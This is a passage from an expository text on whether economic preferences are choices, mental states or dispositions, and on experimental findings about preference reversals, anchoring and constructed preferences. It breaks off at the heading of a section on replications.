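If preferences are choices, the axiom, read causally, means that choosing coffee over tea causes someone to choose the coffee lottery. To test this, we would have to change the first choice and nothing else about the person. Suppose Franz reaches for the coffee and somebody guides his hand to the tea. Whatever in him normally produces his choices is unchanged, so he will still pick the coffee lottery. To make him pick the tea lottery, we would have to change whatever in him produces both choices. Beck concludes that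 this underlying factor causes the choices, and that it is what economists should mean by a preference.

A behaviorist might object that someone whose hand is guided doesn't choose anything. She then has to say what makes a movement a choice. If she says it must come from Franz's own process of deciding, her definition of choice depends on that process.

She could also put the cause outside Franz. On this proposal, which Vredenburgh also discusses, ascribing a preference means claiming that the agent chooses $x$ in context $K$, and a change in the context causes a change in the choice. This works well for prices. If the price of a cappuccino doubles and Franz switches to tea, the price increase caused the switch.

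Beck thinks the behaviorist account works badly for social norms, and illustrates this with an example from Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighborhood Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give, and he is sorry that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everybody else did. A behaviorist can say that Tony gives in contexts where he expects others to give, and that Vince gives in none. But these contexts consist of expectations, so she needs psychology to describe them.

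The behaviorist also has trouble with Tony's regret. A mentalist can treat the regret as evidence of what Tony wants, and so predict that he would give if his neighbors did. Beck argues that a behaviorist has no clear reason to connect the regret with choices Tony hasn't made. She could learn from experience that people who regret a cancelled fair tend to give when others do. That would be enough to predict his choice, but it wouldn't explain why the regret and the giving go together.

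### Coffee before a meeting

Thoma argues that mentalists are no better than behaviorists at explaining choices. In her example, she switches from coffee to tea on the day of an important meeting. A decision theorist can't treat her as indifferent between the two drinks, since on either day she would have made the same choice even if her flatmate had misplaced the drink she wanted.

The theorist therefore needs options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting, when there is plenty left and I'm not late", which Thoma calls fine-grained. Her flatmate would explain the switch by saying that she likes the taste of coffee and wants steady nerves. Thoma argues that these desires, which are coarse-grained because they concern coffee and nerves in general, explain the switch. If a child says she swapped one picture card for another "because I preferred it", we still don't know whether the new card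 was prettier or completed a set. Describing both cards in detail and adding that she preferred the new one would not tell us why she preferred it.

Thoma also doubts that people usually have fine-grained preferences in their heads. For example, on a tired morning she thinks of coffee and makes some. She has never compared coffee-without-a-meeting with tea-without-a-meeting, although she would have made tea if she had had a meeting. Something in her must respond to meetings, but she sees no reason to think it produces a ranking before it produces a choice. It could produce the choice directly. If so, a theorist who wants the simplest account should leave the ranking out.

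Beck answers that a preference need not be something a person is aware of. It can be the whole mechanism that leads to coffee on some days and tea on others. He grants that this explains very little about a single choice, and argues that economists are better at explaining large sets of choices. Suppose we have only seen Thoma choose on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would perfectly summarize the choices we have seen, but it would be false as a claim about the mechanism, because it rules out the switch to tea before a meeting.

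This argument works against a behaviorist who counts only actual choices. One who also counts possible choices can reject the simple function too, since Thoma would choose tea before a meeting. But this behaviorist's definition of preference gives no reason to expect those choices to change together. Suppose Thoma stops minding feeling nervous. A mentalist who thinks one desire explains why she drinks tea before meetings and exams and refuses espresso before flights will expect all three habits to fade. The behaviorist can record the change if it happens. However, the example supports mentalism only about coarse-grained desires, which Thoma already accepts. It doesn't show that the ranking in an economist's model is also a mental state.

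### The dinner guest and the apples

Choices alone can leave a person's preferences unclear, as Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest shows. A host offers her a large, a medium and a small apple, and she takes the medium one. When he offers only the medium and the small, she takes the small one. At home she would take the largest. No single ranking of the apples fits both dinner choices, because she takes the medium over the small in the first and the small over the medium in the second. Sen explains her choices as politeness.

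Dietrich and List point out that several kinds of politeness would produce the same choices. The guest might follow a rule against taking the largest apple at someone else's table, want the host to think well of her, or want to leave him the best apple. In each case she takes the second-largest apple. To tell these explanations apart, we need situations in which they predict different choices. The table shows which apple she would take from the plate of three, assuming that the host would always think it greedy of her to take the largest.

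| Explanation | Nobody could find out what she took | The host can't eat apples |
|---|---|---|
| She follows a rule | Medium | Medium |
| She wants the host's good opinion | Large | Medium |
| She wants him to have the best apple | Medium | Large |

These tests consist of observing more choices, so even Gul and Pesendorfer could run them. They can distinguish the explanations because the explanations make different predictions about choices we have not yet seen. Dietrich and List need a harder case, in which two explanations make the same predictions about every possible choice.

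Suppose a guest takes a medium apple and leaves a larger one on the plate. Two accounts fit this choice. On the first, she would like the large apple, but a rule forbids her to take the largest one. On the second, she has no such rule. She ranks each apple together with its surroundings, and prefers a medium apple with a larger one left on the plate to a large apple with nothing larger left. If we adjust the second ranking to match the rule in every situation, no choice can distinguish the two accounts.

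Gul and Pesendorfer's claim about content implies that these two accounts are one theory in two notations. Dietrich and List think that there is a fact about which account is right. The accounts attribute different processes and experiences to the guest, so what she would truthfully report depends on which one is right. A guest with a rule might say that the large apple tempted her, while a guest with the complicated ranking would say that she didn't want it. Evidence from her brain might also bear on the question. Dietrich and List cite the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who wants a model to match a person's choices and its inner workings to match the processes in the person.

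Here the mentalist seems to be right. Someone who wants the large apple but doesn't take it is in a different state from someone who doesn't want it, and most people know the difference from experience. A behaviorist can reply that economists don't need to care about this difference. That may be a sensible way to divide up the sciences, but it is a weaker claim than denying that the difference exists.

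### Which mental state?

Mentalists disagree about what kind of state a preference is. Daniel Hausman takes it to be a total comparative evaluation, meaning that someone prefers one option to another if she evaluates it as better after considering everything relevant. Politeness is relevant, so on his view a dinner guest who takes the medium apple out of politeness prefers it to the large one. In everyday speech we might say that she preferred the large one but was too polite to take it.

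Beck reads Hausman as leaving no room for people to choose against their preferences, at least when their beliefs are true. Hausman's account is also demanding. Thoma quotes him as calling a complete set of preferences a "remarkable intellectual achievement".

Richard Bradley takes a preference to be a judgment about which option is better, all things considered. Thoma groups his view with Hausman's because on both views a preference sums up a person's reasons, and the person can be aware of it. Thoma's example of the tired morning seems to involve no such preference.

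Dietrich and List identify a preference by its role in motivating action, and they don't require the person to have worked it out or to be aware of it. Thoma on a tired morning could have a preference in this sense, since something in her leads her to choose coffee and would have led her to choose tea before a meeting. Beck thinks the views differ little, because we can read Hausman's evaluation as any process that selects between options by taking all the relevant factors into account.

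Anyone who says that preferences motivate choices then has to say what that motivating role is. Thoma takes the role from everyday talk about desires, and finds that the rankings in economic models don't fit it. Clarke points out that everyday talk is often too vague to define the role. For example, it is hard to say what a person who wants the government to do more about climate change is disposed to do. Beck proposes taking the role from economic theory instead.

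Mentalism is easier to defend, but less interesting, if a preference is whatever in a person produces choices that fit the utility function. Everyone who chooses consistently then has preferences, and a behaviorist can agree that something in them produces their choices. If a preference is instead a considered comparison of options, mentalism makes a substantial claim, but it seems to be false of many ordinary choices.

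### Dispositions

Guala rejects both behaviorism and mentalism. He argues that a preference is a disposition, like the solubility of salt. To say that salt is soluble is to say that it has properties which make it dissolve when someone puts it in water. We can know this and use it without knowing the chemistry. In Guala's notation,

$$C\ [+\ \text{causal basis}] \rightarrow B$$

where $C$ is the set of circumstances, $B$ is the behavior, and the brackets mean that the explanation leaves the causal basis unspecified. For preferences, $C$ includes the agent's beliefs, so Guala's view is not behaviorism.

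The causal basis of a preference can vary, even within one person. In Guala's example, Tony once felt sick after eating a pepperoni pizza. The first time someone offers him another, his stomach turns. The next time he feels fine, but he remembers the food poisoning and decides not to eat the pizza. By the third time he avoids pepperoni out of habit. Three different processes produce the refusals, but in all three cases he prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

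The basis also varies between kinds of agent, and this is Guala's main argument against mentalism. Suppose that one car is ahead of a second in comfort and speed, the second is ahead of a third in comfort and price, and the third is ahead of the first in speed and price. A buyer who saves effort by always taking the car that wins on more counts will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A hiring committee can go round in the same kind of circle for a different reason. Three members rank the candidates Smith, Jones and Brown as follows:

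- Smith, Jones, Brown
- Brown, Smith, Jones
- Jones, Brown, Smith

If the university requires the committee to decide between two candidates at a time by majority vote, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. Every member has a transitive ranking, but the committee does not. We might make the buyer's preferences transitive by changing how a salesman presents the cars, but to do the same for the committee we have to change the voting rules. Guala concludes that psychology can explain the buyer's preferences but not the committee's. He thinks it also can't explain the preferences of robots, which he takes to have a mechanical basis, or of jellyfish, which he takes to have a bio-physical one.

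A functionalist such as Dietrich or List would accept nearly all of this. Functionalists think a state is mental because of the role it plays, and they have always held that many different mechanisms can play the same role. Guala admits that they would take his main premise as support for mentalism. He answers that most economists use "mental" for what the psychology of human decision-making studies, and that no single science of the mental is likely to explain people, committees, crabs and robots. Defining all of their preferences as mental would therefore make no difference to research.

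Guala's account of a person's preference is functionalism under another name. Both sides say that a preference is a real feature of the person that combines with beliefs to produce choices, and Guala calls preferences genuine, causally effective variables. He does take a different position on committees. List and Philip Pettit have argued that groups can be agents with their own attitudes, and Guala sees no reason to call these attitudes mental. But he sees no reason to deny that Tony's preference in the pizza example is psychological.

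## Do different ways of asking reveal the same preference?

Behaviorists, mentalists and Guala agree that a preference ranks options, whatever else it may be. If Franz ranks one lottery ticket above another, it should not matter whether someone offers him a choice between the two or asks how much he would sell each for. Economists and psychologists call this requirement procedure invariance: equivalent elicitation methods must yield the same ordering. The classic test of it uses two bets on a wheel with 36 numbers:

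- The P bet wins 4 dollars with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses 1 dollar.
- The dollar bet wins 16 dollars with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses 1.50 dollars.

The P bet and the dollar bet have nearly the same expected value, 3.86 and 3.85 dollars respectively. Many people choose the P bet but put a higher price on the dollar bet. This is called a preference reversal, where two ways of eliciting preferences produce opposite rankings of the same options.

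One American student considered these bets with points in place of dollars, at 100 points to the dollar. He chose the P bet over the dollar bet all three times. When the experimenter asked three times for his lowest selling price, he gave 400 points each time for the P bet, and 500, 650 and 550 for the dollar bet. Sarah Lichtenstein asked him in an interview whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, and he said he was.

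Answers like his can lose him points. Suppose he buys the dollar bet for 550 points, swaps it for the P bet, which he likes better, and sells that for 400. He agreed to every step, but he is 150 points poorer and has no bet.

### From the laboratory to a casino

Sellers often ask for more than they would accept, so experimenters needed to give them a reason to name honest prices. Most have used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. The owner of a bet states the lowest price at which he would sell it, and a random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells the bet for the full amount of the offer. If it is lower, he plays the bet.

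Suppose the dollar bet is worth 3.85 to Franz. If he asks for 5 and the offer is 4.50, he has to play, although he would rather have the 4.50. If he asks for 3 and the offer is 3.20, he has to sell for less than the bet is worth to him. He can't do better than to ask for 3.85.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran three experiments on students. In the first, students chose between paired imaginary bets and about an hour later named a selling price for each bet. The second used 49 pairs and asked for the most they would pay for each bet, instead of a selling price. In the third, 14 students played for real money. They went through all the questions three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider.

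The psychologists then moved to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972), published in a journal the following year, describes a game with a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and the players' own money. A game took one to four hours, and 44 people finished at least one, including seven Las Vegas dealers. The stakes were modest, since nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents, and the largest loss was $82.75.

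Economists doubted that these findings applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) tried to explain the effect away. They listed reasons it might not matter for economics, such as weak incentives, confused subjects and indifference between the bets. Another was that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, whom students might expect to deceive them. Their first experiment compared a group answering hypothetical questions with a group whose answers determined their pay.

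| Experiment | People | Stakes | Of P bet choices, share with the dollar bet priced higher | Of dollar bet choices, share with the P bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices | 173 | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, buying prices | 66 | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices | 14 | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, casino | 44 | Real | 81% | 10% |
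| Grether and Plott, unpaid group | 44 | Imaginary | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, paid group | 46 | Real | 70% | 13% |

Paying people did not eliminate reversals, and it probably didn't increase them either. The last two rows are often read as showing an increase, but only people who chose the P bet could make the common reversal, and fewer people in the paid group chose it. As a share of all answers, the common reversal came to roughly a quarter in both groups.

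The buying prices are weaker evidence than the rest. Someone who pays for a bet ends up with her winnings minus the price, so even if she always maximizes expected utility, she could choose one bet and offer more for the other. She could not choose one bet and set a higher selling price on the other.

The casino players also faced unfavorable versions of each bet, with wins and losses exchanged, and could pay the dealer to take a bet back. Of the 112 times that players chose the dollar bet from an unfavorable pair, they later paid more to get rid of it 85 times, or 76 percent. The opposite reversal occurred in 20 percent of the cases where it was possible. These figures leave out 182 of the 530 unfavorable pairs, mostly because players put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other. Still, the result is evidence against the explanation that gamblers ask high prices so that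 they can keep playing, because players with that motive would have offered the dealer less.

### Could it be carelessness?

Some of the inconsistency surely is carelessness. The student's own prices for the dollar bet varied by 150 points. To see whether noise could be responsible for all of it, Lichtenstein and Slovic assumed that each answer comes from a single true ranking. Let $p$ be the probability that a person truly ranks the P bet higher. She reports the opposite of her ranking with probability $r$ when she chooses and with probability $s$ when she sets prices. The common reversal, choosing P and pricing the dollar bet higher, then makes up a share $b$ of all answers, and the opposite reversal a share $c$:

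$$b = p(1-r)s + (1-p)r(1-s)$$

$$c = pr(1-s) + (1-p)(1-r)s$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$b - c = (2p-1)(s-r).$$

So noise produces equal numbers of the two reversals only if people are evenly split between the bets ($p = 1/2$) or make errors equally often in both tasks ($r = s$). If 80 percent truly prefer the P bet, and people err 5 percent of the time in choosing but 40 percent of the time in pricing, then $b$ is 31 percent and $c$ is 10 percent. Unequal numbers of reversals therefore don't by themselves refute the noise hypothesis.

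However, the same numbers imply that 77 percent of people will choose the P bet. In the first experiment only 51 percent did, while $b$ was 42.5 percent and $c$ was 3.1 percent. From the full set of answers in each experiment, the psychologists calculated that $p(1-p)$ would have to be between about 0.27 and 0.31. This is impossible, because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25 for any probability $p$. The product is closest to the required range when $p = 1/2$, but then $b$ and $c$ would have to be equal, and they were far apart in all three experiments.

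The noise model might fit if people who truly prefer the P bet misprice far more often than people who truly prefer the dollar bet, but an error that mostly goes one way is a bias. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern either. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), students in the first experiment rated their preference for the P bet at 3.10 on average when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they didn't.

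Another possibility is that people's rankings are imprecise. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, start from the observation that people are somewhat uncertain about many of their choices and valuations. Suppose Franz can't say whether he prefers the P bet or a sum of money when the sum is between $3.40 and $3.90. Because the dollar bet could pay as much as $16, his range of doubt for it is wider, from $3 to $8. If he picks a price at random from each range, he prices the dollar bet higher 87 percent of the time, even if he chooses between the bets by tossing a coin. His answers would then look much like those of the subjects in the table, even though his only bias comes from the shape of his ranges.

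The account also predicts a reversal in the other direction. If Franz has to say what chance of winning some fixed prize would be as good as each bet, the P bet leaves more room for high answers. People should then sometimes choose the dollar bet but value the P bet more. Butler and Loomes examined both kinds of reversal and could find no earlier report of this opposite one.

### Could it be the pricing procedure?

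In the 1980s several theorists argued that the experimenters' method might create reversals. The argument for stating an honest price depends on the independence axiom, the rule that mixing coffee and tea with the same chance of no drink should not change how someone ranks them. If Franz asks for 5 instead of 3.85, the outcome changes only when the offer falls between the two, and independence lets him ignore all the other offers. Without independence, his best price may depend on the whole lottery over offers.

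Karni and Safra (1987), in *"Preference Reversal" and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed that the pricing procedure elicits true values only from people whose preferences are linear in the probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. Other people might have transitive preferences and still find it best to name a higher price for the option they like less.

Segal reached a similar result from a different assumption, that people facing a lottery over lotteries replace each inner lottery with the sum of money they find equally good instead of multiplying out the probabilities. Holt's objection concerned how experimenters usually pay people, which is for one task drawn at random from the whole session. He pointed out that a person might treat the session as one large gamble, so that her choice between two bets depends on the other tasks.

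These are proofs that reversals could arise from the method. Several experiments suggest that mostly they don't:

- Reversals occurred in experiments with imaginary bets, where there was no random offer and no random task to distort anything.
- Cox and Epstein replaced the usual pricing procedure and still observed reversals, as Collins and James (2015) report.
- Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, paid one of two large groups by a method in which prices served only to decide which of two bets a person would play. The paid group did not differ systematically from a group that answered hypothetically.

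In *Artefacts in experimental economics*, Guala (2000) uses the episode as a case study in how experimenters tell a real phenomenon from a product of their instruments. He judges that controlled experiments have discredited the artifact explanation. But the objectors were right that an economist who infers Franz's values from his prices is also relying on a theory of how he responds to the procedure.

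### Circular choices or inflated prices?

If people's stated prices match their preferences, those preferences might be circular. Someone could choose the P bet over the dollar bet, the dollar bet over 4 dollars in cash, and the cash over the P bet. She would then correctly price the dollar bet above 4 and the P bet below 4, and the reversal would be a failure of transitivity.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, explain how regret theory predicts such circles. On this theory people compare what each option would pay in each possible event, and a large gap counts for more than the small gaps that add up to it. To illustrate, take a wheel with three equal sectors and let each gap count as its square:

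| Option | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar bet | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| P bet | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Cash | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The dollar bet beats the cash by 25 to 18, because its gain of 5 in the first sector counts as 25 and its two losses of 3 count as 9 each. The cash beats the P bet by 16 to 8, and the P bet beats the dollar bet by 25 to 10. The theory allows this cycle but rules out the opposite one.

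Loomes and colleagues tested the prediction with choices alone, so that pricing procedures could not affect the results. They still found systematic violations of transitivity, in a pattern analogous to the usual preference reversals.

This shows that circles exist but not how many reversals they explain. To find out, Tversky and colleagues asked people to price the bets, choose between them, and choose between each bet and a sum of cash set in advance. They then examined the reversals in which that sum lay between the person's two prices. Suppose Franz chooses the P bet but prices it at 3.70 and the dollar bet at 5.50, and the cash is 3.85. His choices between the cash and each bet show whether the reversal comes from a circle in his choices or from his prices.

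| Franz's choices against the cash | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar bet over cash, cash over P bet | Intransitive choices | 10.0% |
| Cash over both bets | Dollar bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| Both bets over cash | P bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| P bet over cash, cash over dollar bet | Both mispriced | 18.4% |

Only a tenth of the reversals came from circular choices, while about 84 percent involved pricing the dollar bet too high. That tenth is compatible with the circular choices that Loomes and colleagues found. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) used a general model in which a person's choices vary from one occasion to the next, and also concluded that circular choices are not the main cause of reversals. They found a good deal of regularity among choices and among valuations, but the two kinds of task seemed to involve very different thinking.

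However, "overpriced" is a loaded word. Franz asked 5.50 for a bet that he would give up for 3.85 when someone put the cash in front of him. We could equally say that he undervalues the bet when he chooses. The experiment shows exactly where his price and his choice disagree, but we can call the price the mistake only if we treat the choice as the standard.

### Weights that change with the question

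Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward, usually by too little. The P bet needs hardly any adjustment because its $4 win is almost certain, while the dollar bet starts from $16 and needs a lot. In a choice there is no obvious number to start from.

Their second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs, the difference between the two possible losses correlated strongly (0.82) with how many people chose the P bet, but did not affect how people priced one bet relative to the other. The ratio of the two possible wins correlated with prices (0.55) but not with choices (−0.03).

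Tversky and colleagues generalized the idea as scale compatibility: a feature gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices are in dollars, so people give dollar amounts more weight when pricing options than when choosing between them. Tversky and colleagues found a similar reversal with delayed payments. People tended to choose a smaller, sooner payment but put a higher price on a larger, later one. Theories of risk can't easily explain this reversal, because neither payment was a gamble.

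A way of asking can also give more weight to something other than money. In 1988 Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road safety programs. One would hold deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and the other would hold them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds chose the program that saved more lives. Other people did a matching task, in which one program's cost was missing and they filled in the amount that would make the two programs equally attractive. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

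The three researchers explained this by contingent weighting, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the task. Let $w$ be what a person will spend to save one life, in millions of dollars. The first program saves 70 more lives for 43 million more, so she will prefer it when $70w > 43$, that is, when $w$ is above about 0.61. If her $w$ is 1 while choosing, she will pick the first program. If it falls to 0.3 while matching, she will fill in $12 + 70 \times 0.3 = 33$ million as the fair cost, so 55 million will seem far too much. The researchers found that the more important attribute generally counts for more in choice than in matching. When choosing, people are inclined to ask which program is better on what matters most, whereas matching requires them to trade one quantity against another.

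Preferences can also shift when the form of the answer stays the same. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. On average, people who saw both offered $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller, while people who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without something to compare it with, while anyone can see that a cover is torn.

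In the classic experiment, people choose between bets side by side but usually price them one at a time, so their preferences might reverse because they price each bet in isolation, not because they are asked for a price. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said that his price for the dollar bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) tested this idea in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* by making it easier or harder for people to remember the other bet while valuing one. The reversal rate did not change in the predicted direction. So for bets, the form of the answer seems to matter more than whether people value each bet in isolation.

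### Markets and practice

Economists also reply that people in markets learn. When Chu and Chu traded with people who reversed their preferences, buying and selling bets at the stated prices until their subjects lost money, the reversals mostly stopped within a few rounds. Lichtenstein and Slovic also persuaded most of the students they interviewed after their third experiment to change an answer. Of the 11 students, six did so with little persuasion and three after hearing how they could lose points. The other two insisted that their original answers showed how they felt.

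Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared market and nonmarket settings and varied payment, repetition and feedback. They made reversals less frequent. After several rounds in an auction, people's prices agreed much better with their choices, and the tendency for reversals to run mostly in one direction faded.

In an auction, people see what others are bidding, and after losing money they learn to avoid prices that expose them to loss. Either could bring their prices into line with their choices even if they had no underlying ranking, so consistency alone doesn't show that the market removed a mistake and uncovered one, as an economist may conclude. The experiments show that practice makes people consistent, but most questions about what people want are asked without five rounds of practice.

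### What reversals rule out

Reversals mean that at least one of three claims is false: that a person has one definite ranking of the two bets, that choosing and pricing both express that ranking, and that any errors are random in the way the noise model describes. We can't tell which from the reversals alone.

A mentalist can still believe that the ranking exists without claiming that both methods express it. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote in their casino report that a person's shortcuts may "do an injustice to his underlying system of values", which assumes that such a system exists. On this view, a price is a biased measure of preference, and the researcher's job is to correct it. But it is hard to tell which method is accurate, because the researcher can't observe the underlying preference directly.

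A behaviorist who defines preference by choices from menus can set prices aside as a different kind of behavior, and Franz's choices between pairs of bets may then be consistent. But naming a price is also a choice, and under the usual procedure it has consequences for him. If she counts his prices as evidence, she has to say that he has one ranking for choosing and another for pricing. If she doesn't, she needs a reason, and she can't say that the prices don't reflect what he really wants.

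Someone could also deny that people have a definite ranking before they are asked, either because their preferences are imprecise, as Butler and Loomes suggest, or because people form them only when they have to answer.

This evidence does not cast doubt on most of our preferences. The experimenters paired bets of nearly equal expected value, where a small change in how people weigh odds against payoffs can reverse the order. The results give no reason to expect people to price a 35-in-36 chance of 4 dollars above a 35-in-36 chance of 16 dollars. Ball, Bardsley and Ormerod (2012), in *Do preference reversals generalise?*, add that nearly all the experiments used bets with fully stated odds and payoffs, which are rare outside experiments.

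But close calls are common, and in these cases what a value learner concludes can depend on how the person is asked. A learner that saw only the student's prices would give him the dollar bet, which he had turned down all three times.

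## Are preferences formed in the act of answering?

Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences on the spot instead of reading them off a "master list". He means important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about gambles, jobs, homes and surgery. In this he follows the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who described an "adaptive decision maker".

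This view has a strong and a weak form. On the strong form, nothing in Franz ranks the options before someone asks him, and his answer comes from the question, the setting and chance. On the weak form, he has stored likes, memories and goals but no finished ranking, and he combines them differently depending on how someone asks. A mentalist can accept the weak form, since likes and goals are mental states, but she has to say which way of combining them counts as his preference. If the strong form is true, Franz has no earlier state to report when he answers.

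### How people put an answer together

Payne, Bettman and Johnson start from the fact that thinking takes effort. Suppose Franz is choosing between two flats. He scores each from 0 to 10 on commute, light and quiet, and the commute matters to him one and a half times as much as either of the others.

| | Commute (weight 3) | Light (weight 2) | Quiet (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
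| Flat A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 41 |
| Flat B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 47 |

Franz needs six multiplications, four additions and a comparison to use everything he knows, and he picks flat B. If the agent is waiting for an answer, Franz may compare the flats only on the feature that matters most. That takes one comparison, and he picks flat A, although his scores and weights are the same. According to Payne and his colleagues, people trade accuracy against effort in this way, and under time pressure they look at less information and concentrate on what matters most to them.

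The shortcut is also easier to defend to other people, which may help explain why the most important feature counts for more in choosing than in matching. In one of Slovic's early studies, people who had matched two options to be equally good later tended to choose the one that was better on the most important feature. Slovic lists other ways to make a decision easier, such as ignoring features the options share or bringing in a new consideration that favors one of them. For example, if Franz is leaning toward flat A, he may remember that there is no decent café near flat B.

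When people have to answer with a number, they often start from one at hand and adjust it too little. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the high prices for the dollar bet this way. This effect, called anchoring, can occur even when the starting number is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. People who saw a higher number on the wheel gave higher estimates. Another explanation is that considering a high number brings to mind facts that support a high answer.

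Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, also relies on memory. They suggest that people value a thing by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "why would I keep it?" and "why would I rather have the money?". Recalling answers to one question makes it harder to recall answers to the next, so the order of the questions affects the value. Suppose Franz knows six reasons to keep a mug and six to prefer the money, but can recall only four for whichever question he asks first and two for the other. If he starts from 5 euros and each reason moves the price by 1 euro, he will value the mug at 7 euros when he begins with reasons to keep it, and at 3 euros when he begins with reasons to take the money.

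The three researchers used the theory to explain why people who own a mug usually ask more for it than non-owners would give up to get it. They found that owners tended to think first of reasons to keep the mug, and non-owners of reasons to prefer the money. When the researchers had people consider these reasons in the opposite order, the gap largely disappeared. These results support the weak form, because changing the order matters only if people have reasons in memory to recall.

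### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested how far an irrelevant number could change what people would pay for ordinary goods. They showed six products to 55 students in an MBA class. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The table gives the average stated maximum for four of the products.

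| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Third fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

In every column, the students with the highest digits would pay at least three times as much as those with the lowest. But in every row, students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. The three researchers call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

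They explain it by supposing that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, for example 5 to 30 dollars for the average wine and 10 to 50 for the rare one. If someone offers her the average wine for 25, her range doesn't determine her answer, and almost anything might lead her to say yes. Once she has said yes, she has a precedent. The average wine must be worth at least 25 dollars to her, and the rare wine must be worth more.

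The students might have taken the digits as a hint about the market price, so the researchers next used something that has no market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people, mostly MIT students. They then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and didn't mention a price to the rest. Everyone then named the least they would accept to hear 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times for each length. The average was 60 cents in the group asked about 50 cents, 40 in the group asked about 10, and 44 in the group given no price. People asked for more when the noise was longer, and after nine rounds the groups' prices were no closer together.

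Another experiment used longer noises. Students who started with 100 seconds asked for $3.78, and asked for $7.15 when they reached 600 seconds. Students who started with 600 seconds asked for $5.16, and asked for $2.01 when they reached 100 seconds. Both groups charged more for the longer noise, but what they charged for 600 seconds depended on whether it came first or last.

The students' social security numbers had no detectable effect on how they ranked the noise among ten other annoyances. On average, they put it between missing a bus by a few seconds and discovering a spoiled carton of milk. Anchors can affect choices that don't involve money, however. When people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar, those who had first considered one minute of noise would listen for 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered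 three minutes would listen for 162. People seem to have known roughly how bad the noise was but not how much of something else it was worth, which fits the weak form.

The same three researchers defend something closer to the strong form in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, named after the boy who persuades his friends that whitewashing a fence is a treat. They report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

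### Why orderly answers are weak evidence

An economist who varied only the length of the noise would see orderly data. Suppose a person's price is $k \cdot g(t)$, where $t$ is the length, $g$ is how the price rises with length, and $k$ is a starting level that depends on the anchor. If the person asks for 66 cents for 60 seconds and 28 cents for 10, the ratio is about 2.4, and $k$ cancels out of it. Ariely and colleagues found that these ratios were about the same whatever the anchor. So the economist can learn $g$ from how people respond to changes in length, but not whether $k$ would have been different on another day.

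Orderly purchases don't even require a $g$. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who choose at random from what they can afford will still buy less of a good when its price rises. If Franz has 12 euros and spends a random share of it on rice, he will buy 6 kilos on average when rice costs 1 euro and 3 kilos when it costs 2.

Memory can also produce consistency. Someone who remembers all her earlier choices and refuses to contradict them will never violate transitivity, even if her first choice was an accident. A behaviorist can accept this and say that her preference is whatever pattern resulted, but must then also say that a student with different digits would have had a different preference for wine. Ariely and colleagues instead distinguish "revealed" from "true" preferences, which a behaviorist can't do.

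### The replications

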